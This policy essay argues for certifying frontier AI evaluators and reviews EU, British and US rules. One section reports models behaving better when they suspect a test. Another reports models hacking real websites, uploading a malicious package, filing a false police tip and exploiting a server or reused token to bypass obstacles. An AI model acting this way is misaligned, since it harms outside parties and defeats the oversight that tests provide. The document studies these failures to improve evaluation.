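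The novices may also have used the models badly. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. But people who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells. Hong and colleagues conclude that benchmarks may exaggerate how much AI helps untrained people, and that their own trial may underestimate what more proficient novices could do. They also caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The participants used models from mid-2025, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable.

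Much of the skill the trial required had little to do with AI. Setting a pass mark for each task took knowledge of biology, and the first attempts were wrong. During the second day, the team relaxed the conditions for moving on because so few people had passed the opening test of measuring liquids. After the laboratory work, they also cut the threshold for virus production to a fifth of the original. They did this before learning who had used AI, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour one group.

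To keep that information from them, two coordinators who had no part in the assessment collected the samples, which participants had labelled with code names, and mixed the two groups' samples together. The team also blocked AI tools on the non-AI group's computers and phones. Four people in that group admitted they still used AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change any conclusions.

The main statistical problem was that the team overestimated how many people would succeed. It had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result therefore doesn't prove that AI gave no help, and a certification candidate who read it that way should lose marks.

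A candidate's view of whether a 1.4-fold increase is dangerous would be much harder to mark. Hong and colleagues note that there is no agreement on how much help to a novice is enough to matter. Two competent evaluators could both read the trial correctly and still judge the danger differently. One might emphasise that the increase was modest and could be zero, while the other might point out that the interval extends to 2.6 and that even a small increase matters if many people try.

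### When a model suspects a test

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they seem to be in a test. Willison, a software developer, quotes the safety report for Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. One set of tests presented extreme situations, including opportunities to attempt a murder and to frame someone for financial crimes. Anthropic withheld the full results because the model had often written that it suspected a test. The tests were many variants of only three scenarios, so Anthropic expected that the model had also recognised the test at times without mentioning it.

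Anthropic found that a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, generally complied better with safety expectations when it suspected it was being tested, according to Upstox, an Indian brokerage that also publishes news. Anthropic described the effect as moderate.

Even a moderate effect can distort a result. The misbehaviour rate that an evaluator measures is

r = aT + (1 − a)R

where a is the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, T is its rate of misbehaviour in those runs and R is its rate in the others. Suppose that T is 1%, R is 10% and the model suspects a test in 90% of runs. The evaluator will measure a rate of 1.9%. If the model suspects a test only 5% of the time in ordinary use, it will misbehave there at a rate of about 9.6%, five times as often.

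Evaluators could correct for this if they knew how often the model suspected a test and how it behaved when it did. But the transcripts show suspicion only when the model mentions it. The network advises reporting these mentions and describes measuring unspoken suspicion as an open line of research.

Anthropic argued that its improved tests, tools for examining the model's internal workings and observations from pilot use were enough to reveal any important problems in Claude Opus 4.6. That may be right, since these sources have different weaknesses, but evaluators can reasonably disagree. An outside evaluator would need access to all of the evidence to check the argument, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the conclusion. An examiner could ask a candidate for a licence to list the evidence she would want, but few examiners could say with confidence how much of it would be enough.

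### Tests that reached real websites

A model can also mistake the real world for a test. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had attacked real computer systems during cyber security exercises. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company found three incidents across six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing firm, had left internet access on.

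A wider search of 481 million transcripts brought the number of cases to four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. One model had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and another had attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Anthropic attributed the incidents only partly to the connection. It also found that Claude had tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and had sometimes been willing to cause harm to finish a task. Claude Opus 4.6 had become more cautious when it suspected a test, but in these exercises the belief that nothing was real may have made the models bolder. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that a model will always look safer than it is when it believes it is being tested.

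On 9 October 2026 Anthropic described further cases, some from evaluations and some from its staff's own use of the models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports one from 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending information to the police. The model submitted the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

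Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, 72 days later. It told the police on 7 October by most accounts, or 8 October according to its own report. The police website had marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

In other cases, models worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. One could not reach a university tool it needed for a scientific analysis, so it exploited a flaw in the university's server and ran commands there. Another, while helping a researcher with a statistics project, used an access token from a state agency's public dashboard to query a database without paying the fee. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact. It suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

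Better-trained staff could have prevented some of these failures, but others needed a technical barrier.

| Failure | What trained staff could have done | Technical barrier |
|---|---|---|
| A cyber security exercise had a live internet connection | Tested the connection before starting | A network with no route to the internet |
| The instructions for the web page task did not forbid submitting forms | Asked what the model might do on a police, hospital or government page | Software that blocks submissions |
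| A model worked around a restriction during ordinary research | Little, unless they were watching at the time | Software that stops the action before it happens |
| Nobody noticed the false tip for 72 days | Read a sample of transcripts each week | Automated monitoring of every transcript |

The open connection was the most preventable problem. Checking for one takes minutes and requires no theory of how models behave, much like having a hose full of water ready before a training fire. A practical examination could include a test environment with a hidden connection and fail any candidate who starts the model without finding it.

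Clearer instructions for the web page task would probably have helped, but might not have been enough. The model was told not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, and this list did not cover the false tip. Yet Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes another case in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. Even a candidate who writes excellent instructions depends on the model to follow them.

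People also could not have read 481 million transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that watches for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a human. Automated monitors also found several mistakes in how staff had set up test environments, none of which had led to a compromise of outside systems. Evaluators still have to judge whether such tools work. Anthropic reported in October that its new tools blocked every case it had described. If its staff built the tools with those cases in mind, the result is inflated in the same way as a score on questions used to choose the prompt, and is much weaker evidence of how the tools would handle a new case.

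According to Bot Mutiny, Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, argued that the disclosures underlined the need for independent verification. Independence would particularly help with disclosure, since developers otherwise decide what to publish. But evaluators need competence as well as independence, since an outside firm had built the exercises behind the cyber security incidents.

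### Why accidents may not correct the standard

When a decompression table was wrong, divers usually learned of it within hours. In Philadelphia, the police did not know anything had happened until Anthropic told them. A search of old records uncovered the cyber security incidents. If these had been spread evenly across the 141,006 runs, an evaluator who did 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of causing at least one, so she could have followed an unsafe practice for years and kept a clean record.

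These actions left a trace, but a dangerous ability that an evaluator misses may not, either because nobody uses it or because investigators never connect the harm to the model.

Suppose that evaluators test 20 new models a year, one of which has a dangerous ability, and that they miss the danger 30% of the time. If each missed danger has a 5% chance of causing visible harm, the expected number of visible failures is

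20 × 1/20 × 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015 a year

or about one every 67 years. A certificate that halved the evaluators' error rate would reduce this to about one every 133 years. The improvement would be large, but nobody could detect it by counting accidents. Crane deaths are far more frequent, and even 26 years of American figures could not settle whether certification had helped.

The harm might also surface only once and be very large. Investigators could then establish that an evaluator had missed something, but they would struggle to tell whether she had worked badly or had followed a standard that would have led anyone to the same mistake. If she had worked badly, the remedy is better training or the loss of her certificate. If the standard was at fault, the examination would have helped spread the same blind spot to every certified evaluator.

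False alarms are hard to detect too. If an evaluator reports a danger, the developer adds safeguards, and no harm follows, the warning may have been either correct or mistaken. Evaluators who exaggerate risks would therefore learn no more about their errors from experience than those who overlook risks.

Retesting gives evaluators some feedback without an accident. If a second team draws out an ability that the first team reported as absent, the first team learns of its mistake, possibly within weeks. Full logs make retesting much more useful because the teams can compare prompts, tools and computing budgets to see what made the difference. But even a successful retest shows only what the model can do, not whether anyone would have used that ability to cause harm.

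## Who may evaluate frontier AI under present rules and proposals

By December 2026 the European Union had written criteria for evaluators of frontier AI, Britain had begun to organise a profession for people who check AI systems, and six American companies had promised the White House they would hire outside auditors. None of these arrangements includes an examination for evaluators. In Europe and the United States, the developer usually decides whether an evaluator is good enough.

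### The European criteria

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it treats as posing a "systemic risk". The duties have applied since August 2025, and developers can meet them by following a voluntary Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers may depart from the Code if they comply in some other way, much as British diving contractors may depart from HSE's codes.

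The rules on evaluators are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which is one part of the Code. It names four risks that developers must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. A team that tests a model for one of these risks must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. The Code lists three "indicative qualifications", any one of which counts:

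- a doctorate, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience, relevant to the risk
- having designed a published evaluation method for the risk that is either peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years' work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is nascent, equivalent experience from studying it or working in a neighbouring one

Suppose that a developer is choosing people to test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon.

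| Candidate | Indicative qualification for this test? |
|---|---|
| A virologist with a doctorate who has never tested an AI model | Yes, but her colleagues must supply the technical skill |
| An engineer without a degree who designed a published, widely used test of whether models can help make such weapons | Yes |
| A hacker with ten years' professional experience | No, though he would have one for cyber attacks |
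| A graduate who has spent a year testing models for loss of control | Probably not; for loss of control she might, because that field is new |

Because the list is only indicative, a developer could also defend a team that had none of these qualifications.

All three are credentials that a candidate can hold without showing an examiner what she can do. Designing a widely used test comes closer to demonstrating skill, since other evaluators have had the chance to find its flaws, but a test may also be popular because it is cheap to run. Experience is weak evidence of skill because evaluators get so little feedback on their work.

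Credentials are practical because a developer can check them in an afternoon and the requirements don't need rewriting whenever a new model comes out. The Code also applies them to teams, which suits work that may need a biologist and a programmer rather than one person who is moderately good at both.

A well-qualified team can still do poor work if the developer gives it too little time or access. The Code therefore calls for enough computing power, engineers to fix faulty tests, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. These conditions may affect the quality of an evaluation as much as the team's credentials.

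### When a developer must use outsiders

The Code normally requires independent external evaluators to test the model as well. They must have significant expertise in the risk, and skill and experience in evaluating models. They must also have information security procedures and agree to protect any commercial secrets they see.

The experience requirement is stricter than the one for a developer's own staff, and it makes no allowance for new fields. It could exclude a new organisation that has capable staff but has never evaluated a model. Such an organisation might first have to work under an established evaluator, as American diving school graduates did as apprentices.

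A developer may skip the external evaluation if its model is roughly as safe as, or safer than, an earlier one that has been through the full process or was already on the market when the Code appeared. The developer must find no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and the new model must score no more than negligibly higher than the old one on quick tests of its abilities. This reserves scarce evaluators for the models that most need evaluation. But the developer makes the comparison itself, so if its quick tests miss a new ability, outsiders might never look for it.

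The Code also excuses a developer that tries and fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. The developer must start searching early, for instance by holding a public call for 20 business days, and must promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. If it still appoints nobody, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risk is acceptable.

The Code gives no method for estimating that uncertainty, but a simple example suggests how large it could be. Suppose that 5 models in 100 have a dangerous ability and that a developer's own tests miss 30% of them, or 1.5 on average. If the tests raise no false alarms, 96.5 models pass, and about 1.6% of those are dangerous. Adding an outside team that also misses 30%, but for different reasons, would cut this to about 0.5%, roughly a third as much. The reduction would be smaller if both teams used the same methods and tended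 to miss the same dangerous models.

The exception covers a developer that fails to *appoint* a qualified evaluator, which is broader than failing to find one. If the only qualified evaluator turned down the job because the contract let the developer edit the report, the developer might still rely on the exception. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, receives a report on each model and could challenge that claim, but it needs enough experts of its own to do so. The people who led the chapter's drafting urged the Commission to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff.

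Another rule bars developers from storing or analysing evaluators' prompts or the model's replies without the evaluators' permission. Otherwise the test questions could end up in the next model's training data.

### The objection to credentials

*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, argued that the draft's requirements for evaluators, such as a doctorate, favoured one type of evaluator without evidence that such people did better work. It added that in a large company a research team may devise a test while security engineers run it, so a single list of qualifications would not fit everyone involved. It proposed keeping the criteria optional until the field had verifiable standards.

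The complaint about evidence is fair, because nobody seems to have compared evaluators with and without doctorates on the same models. Similarly, nobody had shown that certifying crane operators by lifting capacity made lifts safer. The final Code still mentions a doctorate but accepts equivalent research or engineering experience instead.

The paper also recommended that external evaluation itself be optional, because the AI Act allows developers to choose internal or external testing and qualified outsiders were scarce. It proposed encouraging external testing when a model posed more risk than existing ones and the developer lacked the expertise to assess that risk but could find a qualified evaluator.

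Under the condition about expertise, outsiders matter only as a source of extra skill. A developer with the best biologists would still have a commercial reason to accept a reassuring result, and the paper's approach would not particularly encourage it to bring in anyone else. The paper suggested more flexible ways to involve outsiders, such as letting them contribute to internal tests or paying them to report flaws. These could add useful knowledge, but the developer would still control the overall conclusion.

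### Why Britain chose to certify people first

In September 2025 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) compared three ways of improving AI assurance, a market that employs an estimated 12,500 people. Many work on matters far from frontier AI, such as checking a company's software for bias or reviewing how it manages its AI systems.

| Approach | What receives the mark of quality | Main benefit, according to DSIT | Main difficulty, according to DSIT |
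|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | A person | Firms can show that their staff have the right skills | It depends on training and qualifications that the field largely lacks |
| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | Customers know what to expect from different providers | It is slow and costly, and could imply agreement where none exists |
| Accreditation | A firm | Customers can look up credible providers | Firms' services vary widely and there are few standards to assess them against |

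DSIT uses "registration" in the strict sense of joining a professional register, which admits people only after their skills and experience have been checked against a standard.

DSIT decided to certify people first because it thought the market was not mature enough to benefit fully from the other two approaches. Process certification seemed especially unsuitable for AI. DSIT cited a 2021 survey about the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, which found that approval took six months to a year on average and that many firms opted out because of the cost. An AI developer could release several models while waiting for approval. A certified process is also hard to change, so certifying people makes it easier to adopt better methods as they appear.

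The lack of agreement that counted against certifying processes also makes it hard to examine people. DSIT partly avoided this problem by postponing the examination. It said that creating a regulated industry body and professional standard immediately might be premature, and asked for a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework first. Evaluators can agree to disclose who pays them even if they disagree on how long to spend drawing out a model's abilities.

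DSIT also thought existing certificates, such as the private ones in AI red-teaming, were of uncertain quality. No organisation accredited by UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service, issued one.

DSIT suggested that the first certificate cover AI auditing, which it considered relatively mature. DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute for AI, had studied auditors' skills and found that every auditor needed to understand risks and regulation and to judge how a system affected society. Auditors of a company's governance relied more on leadership and strategy, while technical auditors needed deeper knowledge of complex systems. Firms mostly trained their own staff because outside courses were expensive and taught little that auditors could use.

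A certificate with this content might help a bank choose someone to review its lending software, but METR could learn little from it about whether the holder could work out why an agent had scored so well on a programming task. DSIT distinguished AISI's work on the security risks of advanced AI from assurance across the rest of the industry, so a British assurance profession could develop for years without an examination for frontier evaluators.

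### What the British consortium had produced by late 2026

The group set up to build the profession began work in June 2026, nine months after DSIT announced it. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes the group's launch, with BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, as chair. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists the other founding organisations as UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory, the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. The group also includes two independent experts.

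None of these organisations mainly tests frontier models. The consortium has observers and an industry advisory group led by techUK, so evaluators may have other ways to contribute. But if the consortium later writes an examination for evaluators, the draft ISO standard would require it to involve people who do the job.

BCS has an interest in the outcome. It called for a register of AI assurance professionals before the consortium existed, and it already handles applications for professional titles in cyber security. Milton Friedman's warning about trades that write their own entry requirements applies here. However, BCS also has the experience to run a register, and consortium members such as UKAS could resist requirements that served mainly to bring in fees.

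The consortium has five groups, each with something to deliver in the first year.

| Group | First-year task |
|---|---|
| Skills | Set out the skills and competencies that practitioners need |
| Ethics and registration | Write a voluntary code and a process for recognising people who follow it |
| Information access | State what assurance providers need to see |
| Data standards | Recommend standards and ways to make the British scheme work abroad |
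| Building the profession | Recommend a route to formal recognition |

The information group's work may matter to frontier evaluators sooner than the other groups' work. DSIT reported that providers often struggled to get the information they needed because developers worried about secrets or had not kept suitable records. A secure enclave, a protected computing environment that lets outsiders test a system without exposing confidential material, might help. AISI and Anthropic have tried this with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology. An agreed list of the information evaluators need would make it easier to see when a developer had withheld something.

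By late September 2026 the code of ethics, the skills framework and the map of information needs were still under way, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). Britain had no agreed framework of competencies for AI assurance and no professional body to uphold standards. If the consortium keeps to its timetable, these first documents should be ready around June 2027. The consortium has not yet decided whether the profession should have a certificate, a register or both, so the date of any first examination is unknown.

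### Fifteen interviews about certification

The Ada Lovelace Institute also worked with the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, on 15 interviews about turning AI assurance into a profession. The interviews found support for certification, but disagreement over which competencies to require and who should award the certificate. Some interviewees also feared that any certificate would soon be out of date.

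Fifteen interviews can show that people disagree, but not how common each view is. This disagreement would be hard to settle with a larger survey. The survey for the American software examination found broad agreement on topics because it is easy to agree that testing matters. In AI assurance, the choice of competencies also depends on what the certificate is for. A lawyer who reviews governance and an engineer who attacks safeguards could each be right to consider the other's syllabus a waste of time.

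Each possible certifier has a different weakness. A professional body gains from having more members, an industry body may be reluctant to offend developers, and a government department may struggle to hire people who know more than the candidates. Splitting the work among several bodies, as Britain does for security testers, could limit these problems.

The fear of obsolescence seems well founded. Giving agents open internet access was still common practice in July 2026, but by October Anthropic had suspended it in its own evaluations. An evaluator who passed an examination that June might have learned an answer to an important safety question that was wrong by October.

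### American promises, laws and bills

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company agreed to four layers of control: monitoring its models, having an internal team check that the monitoring works, bringing in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls, and reporting to a committee of independent directors.

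The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force overseeing the accord has no legal authority.

On 3 December the companies and the task force agreed on dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December. That left 19 working days, one fewer than the European Code suggests for a public call alone. The companies had known since September that they would need an auditor, so some may already have been searching. But six large developers looking for auditors in the same month could easily approach the same few organisations.

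The commitments set a date for hiring auditors but don't specify their qualifications. They also leave some doubt about what the auditors would do. In September, the auditor's task was to assess whether a company's controls worked. That could mean checking whether staff had investigated alerts and fixed the problems they found, which a large accounting firm might do well. Monitoring "model safety" sounds more like testing the model itself, which needs people like those at METR. A company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor who is excellent at one of these tasks but might be very poor at the other.

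The timetable also lacks a deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies' minimum standards for their controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the directors' committees aim to meet by the same day. An auditor hired at the end of December would have a month before the first meeting, and might have no finished standard to audit against for some or all of that month.

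The accord could lead to something more formal. Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. American stockbrokers work under such a system. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which the brokerage industry funds, examines them before they may sell shares to the public. Its examinations have force because federal law requires brokerage firms to belong to it, and a government agency supervises it. Without a similar law, developers could ignore any examination that an AI body wrote for evaluators.

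California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier AI developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, before releasing a new model, to report how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer can comply by reporting that it used none. Disclosure may still embarrass a company into hiring evaluators, but readers of the report have no standard for judging whether those evaluators are competent.

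As introduced in 2025, another Californian bill, Senate Bill 813, would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection against lawsuits. That protection would have created the demand that the software engineering licence lacked. It might also have tempted developers to choose the most lenient certifier, so the scheme would have depended heavily on how strictly the attorney general supervised the certifiers. The legislature did not pass the bill that year.

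*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three of the major bills before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Developers would no longer choose their evaluators, but the government would have to hire them without an agreed test of competence.

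The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 grade the audit instead of the auditor. The levels range from short audits of particular systems to continuous verification that would hold up even if a company tried to deceive its auditors. A grade cannot show whether the auditor understood the evidence, so two teams with the same access could produce audits of the same level but very different quality. To address that problem, Brundage and colleagues separately call for auditors to be accredited.

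| American measure | Does it qualify people or firms? | Who chooses or approves the evaluator? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Neither | The developer | Voluntary; companies to hire auditors by 31 December |
| Senate Bill 53 (California) | Neither | The developer, if it uses one | In force |
| Senate Bill 813 (California), as introduced | Firms | The attorney general approves the certifiers | Not passed in 2025 |
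| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators would do some of the work | The government | Discussion draft |
| AI Assurance Levels | Neither; they grade audits | The proposal adds accreditation for auditors | Proposal only |

### Who pays the evaluators

Under the accord and the European Code, the developer appoints the outside evaluator and usually pays for the work. An evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to avoid unwelcome conclusions. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest compared with purely internal review. How much it reduces them depends on who can dismiss the assessor.

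Under the accord, a committee of independent directors is supposed to receive the auditor's reports. Shareholders rely on a similar arrangement for company accounts. This arrangement should make it harder for a manager to hide a bad result, but the directors still owe their duties to the company, which may profit from releasing a model whose risks fall on other people.

METR relies mainly on donations, which free an evaluator from depending on the developer's fees. But donors who give because they fear an AI catastrophe might be more impressed by alarming results than by reassuring ones. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is some evidence against a bias towards alarming results, since its staff concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold. One case cannot rule out subtler influence, such as on which risks an organisation chooses to study. Publishing the methods and logs,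 where safe, would let people with other funding check the result.

Government funding does not guarantee neutrality either. DSIT's plan for the assurance profession is also meant to promote economic growth. The department hopes that the British assurance market will grow from about £1 billion in 2024 to more than £18.8 billion by 2035, and that better assurance will persuade more businesses to adopt AI. A certificate that many people can pass would help the market grow quickly, but one that distinguishes the best evaluators from the merely adequate may have to fail many candidates.

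Personal ties are harder to avoid than financial ones, because the people who know most about frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them. The leaders of the European Code's safety chapter praised AISI for recruiting experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AISI had approached candidates directly, offered pay well above normal government rates and sped up its hiring. The leaders wanted the Commission to do the same. Such recruits know where a developer's tests are likely to be weak, but they may also hold shares in a former employer or hope to return to it.

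Waiting periods between jobs, which Brundage and colleagues recommend, would reduce these conflicts but also reduce the number of evaluators available. Suppose an evaluator alternates between three years with a developer and three with an auditor. A one-year wait at each move would keep her off frontier models for two years in every eight, so a quarter of the people on this path would be unavailable at any time. Requiring evaluators to sell their shares and stay away from their former employer's models would let more of them keep working, but it would not stop someone from going easy on a company she hoped to join.

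### Whether there are enough evaluators

According to the lobbying paper on the European Code, there were few expert external assessors, while DSIT counted about 12,500 people working in British AI assurance. Both can be right, since very few of the 12,500 are likely to test models for biological or cyber risks. British firms also told DSIT they struggled to find staff with the full range of skills.

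How serious the shortage is depends partly on how many models need testing. If ten developers each released three models a year and outsiders tested every model for all four of the European Code's named risks, they would have to do 120 evaluations a year. If each evaluation took a team 20 of its 220 working days a year, the work would need about 11 teams. In practice it would need more, because a team that specialises in biology can't cover for one that specialises in hacking, and developers often release models around the same time.

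The number of outside teams needed could rise quickly if the rules covered more models. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The leaders of the safety chapter drafted it assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold. With 200 models a year and the same assumptions, outside evaluation would require about 73 teams. Some models would be exempt because they are no riskier than an earlier one, but raising the threshold would still be much quicker than training another 60 teams.

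A certificate could ease the shortage or make it worse. DSIT expects clearer routes into the work to attract people, and a biologist may be more willing to leave her laboratory for a job with a recognised qualification. But a compulsory certificate would turn away some people who now do the work well and lack the time or paperwork to qualify. In Europe, a shortage of qualified outside evaluators would also let more developers go ahead using only their own tests, because the Code allows this when a developer cannot appoint an outside evaluator.

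## A workable certificate for AI evaluators

A certificate could ease the shortage of evaluators or worsen it, depending on its design. The illustrative scheme below combines rules from the trades and computing. No certifier offers it, and details such as the number of supervised assignments are guesses that a pilot program would have to test.

The certificate's outline resembles a proposal by Brundage and colleagues for a basic tier of certification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, followed by endorsements in specialisms such as biosecurity. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), the source of the 15 interviews on AI assurance, also recommends separate tracks.

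### An illustrative scheme

| Part | Rule | Case behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Common core | A written paper on statistics, record-keeping, secure test environments and reporting | Ten governments' testing bodies have already agreed on much of this |
| Tracks | Separate certificates for biology, cyber security and loss of control | British divers qualify for one class of work at a time |
| Practical test | Candidates look for flaws that examiners have planted in a test setup | CREST can mark its practical by computer because its examiners planted the flaws |
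| Supervised assignments | Three evaluations under a certified lead | New crane operators typically needed one to three years to become fully qualified |
| Named lead | One certified person answers for each evaluation and signs the report | Diving supervisors and CHECK team leaders |
| Employer's approval | The employer confirms in writing that the lead can handle this model and these tools | The 2018 American crane rule |
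| Renewal | A short test every 12 months on what has changed | OffSec's permanent certificate, which makes no allowance for change |
| Incident reports | A panel can revise the syllabus within 30 days | The Boulder fire, whose main cause was missing from the training manuals |
| Withdrawal | An outside panel can remove a certificate for misconduct | British diving law, which has no procedure for striking off a careless diver |

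Only the person who leads an evaluation would need the certificate. The rest of the team could work without one, just as unlicensed engineers can work on a building whose design a licensed engineer approves. The rule would cover both developers' own evaluators and outside evaluators, with no industrial exemption like the one for American software engineers.

The certificate would be voluntary at first, so it would need buyers who asked for it. Britain created demand for certified penetration testers by reserving some government work for them. A government institute that hires outside evaluators could do the same, and developers could promise to use certified lead evaluators for any evaluation they rely on when deciding whether to release a model.

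Each track would cover what a lead needs to know in one field. A biology lead has to judge whether a model's advice would work in a laboratory, and a cyber security lead has to judge whether an attack would succeed against a defended system. A loss-of-control lead might have to review a developer's argument that its monitoring would catch a misbehaving model. Examiners could give her marks for the evidence she asks to see and for saying what would change her mind, instead of marking her conclusion as right or wrong.

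A candidate who passed both tests would hold a provisional certificate while she completed her supervised assignments. Her supervisor could see what an examination leaves out, such as whether she asks for more time when a developer presses for an answer. Firms that audit AI agents can already qualify in a similar way. One such firm, Sensiba, has provisional accreditation to check agents against the AIUC-1 standard and will receive full accreditation once it completes an audit under observation.

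At first, no certified leads would be available to supervise candidates. British diving law handled a similar problem by accepting certificates from the previous system. Experienced evaluators could likewise count three past evaluations as their supervised assignments, though they would still have to take the practical test.

The incident panel would collect reports of near misses as well as harm and send each correction to every certificate holder. With such a panel, evaluators elsewhere could have learned within weeks of AISI's July 2026 incident that some common settings for cyber security exercises were unsafe, whereas firefighters waited 13 months for the federal report on the Lairdsville death.

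Misconduct would include falsifying a result, hiding a conflict of interest, leaking examination material or signing a report that a developer had distorted. An evaluator who followed the standard and still missed a danger would keep her certificate, because otherwise evaluators would have a strong reason to hide their mistakes. Two people whom Groves and colleagues interviewed wanted regulators to enforce professional rules. If no regulator took this on, a panel with a majority from outside the AI industry could decide cases and publish its reasons, neither of which CREST did after its examination notes leaked.

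### One performance requirement in full

The fire service's format states a task and an observable result. This suits AI evaluation because it separates what an examiner can see from what the candidate has to know. The following requirement belongs to the common core.

| Part | Checking a test environment before an AI agent runs in it |
|---|---|
| Task | Inspect the environment, report its flaws and decide whether the run may start |
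| Conditions | A colleague has built a cyber security exercise. The candidate has administrator access, the instructions for the agent, a network diagram that may be wrong and the logs of a short trial run. She has one working day |
| Required knowledge | How an agent can reach outside systems through proxies, software libraries or tools; how it can find answers left in the environment; which errors raise or lower a score; why written instructions cannot replace a technical barrier; whom to alert if an agent gets out |
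| Observable result | She tries to connect to the internet from every machine the agent can use, and closes every route she finds. She lists the other flaws with evidence, and states how each could affect the score. She refuses to start the run until someone has fixed the serious ones. Another evaluator could repeat her checks from her notes |

Finding the open connection would be compulsory, as the mask seal is in the Massachusetts breathing apparatus test. The candidate would have to test the connection herself because documents can be wrong, as they were in Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises.

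### How many flaws to plant

Suppose that the examiners plant ten flaws and a candidate must find eight. If she has the same chance p of finding each one, and finding one does not affect her chance of finding another, her chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(10, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 8, 9 and 10

where k is the number of flaws she finds and C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k flaws from ten. A candidate who finds 60% of flaws on average passes about 17% of the time. One who finds 90% fails about 7% of the time.

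Planting 30 flaws and requiring 24 keeps the pass mark at 80% but leaves less to luck.

| Share of flaws the candidate finds on average | Chance of passing with 8 of 10 | Chance of passing with 24 of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | 2% |
| 70% | 38% | 16% |
| 80% | 68% | 61% |
| 90% | 93% | 97% |

The difference grows if candidates can retake the test. With three attempts, the 60% candidate has a 42% chance of passing the ten-flaw test at least once, but only a 5% chance of passing the 30-flaw test. A certifier that used the short test would need to limit retakes or require training between attempts.

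These figures make the longer test look more informative than it is, because a candidate's results on flaws in the same setup tend to be correlated. Someone who misunderstands how a network works may miss four flaws for that one reason. If the 30 flaws were spread evenly over three setups, and results within each had a modest correlation of 0.1, the test would be about as informative as one with 16 independent flaws. Using more setups with fewer flaws in each would help, though each setup takes time to build and to learn.

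The compulsory flaw also makes the test harder to pass. In the ten-flaw version, a candidate with a 90% chance of finding each flaw, including the open connection, would fail about 15% of the time instead of 7%. Examiners could avoid most of the extra failures by publishing the compulsory check in advance, as Massachusetts does. Candidates would then know that they must test the connection, but not where it is.

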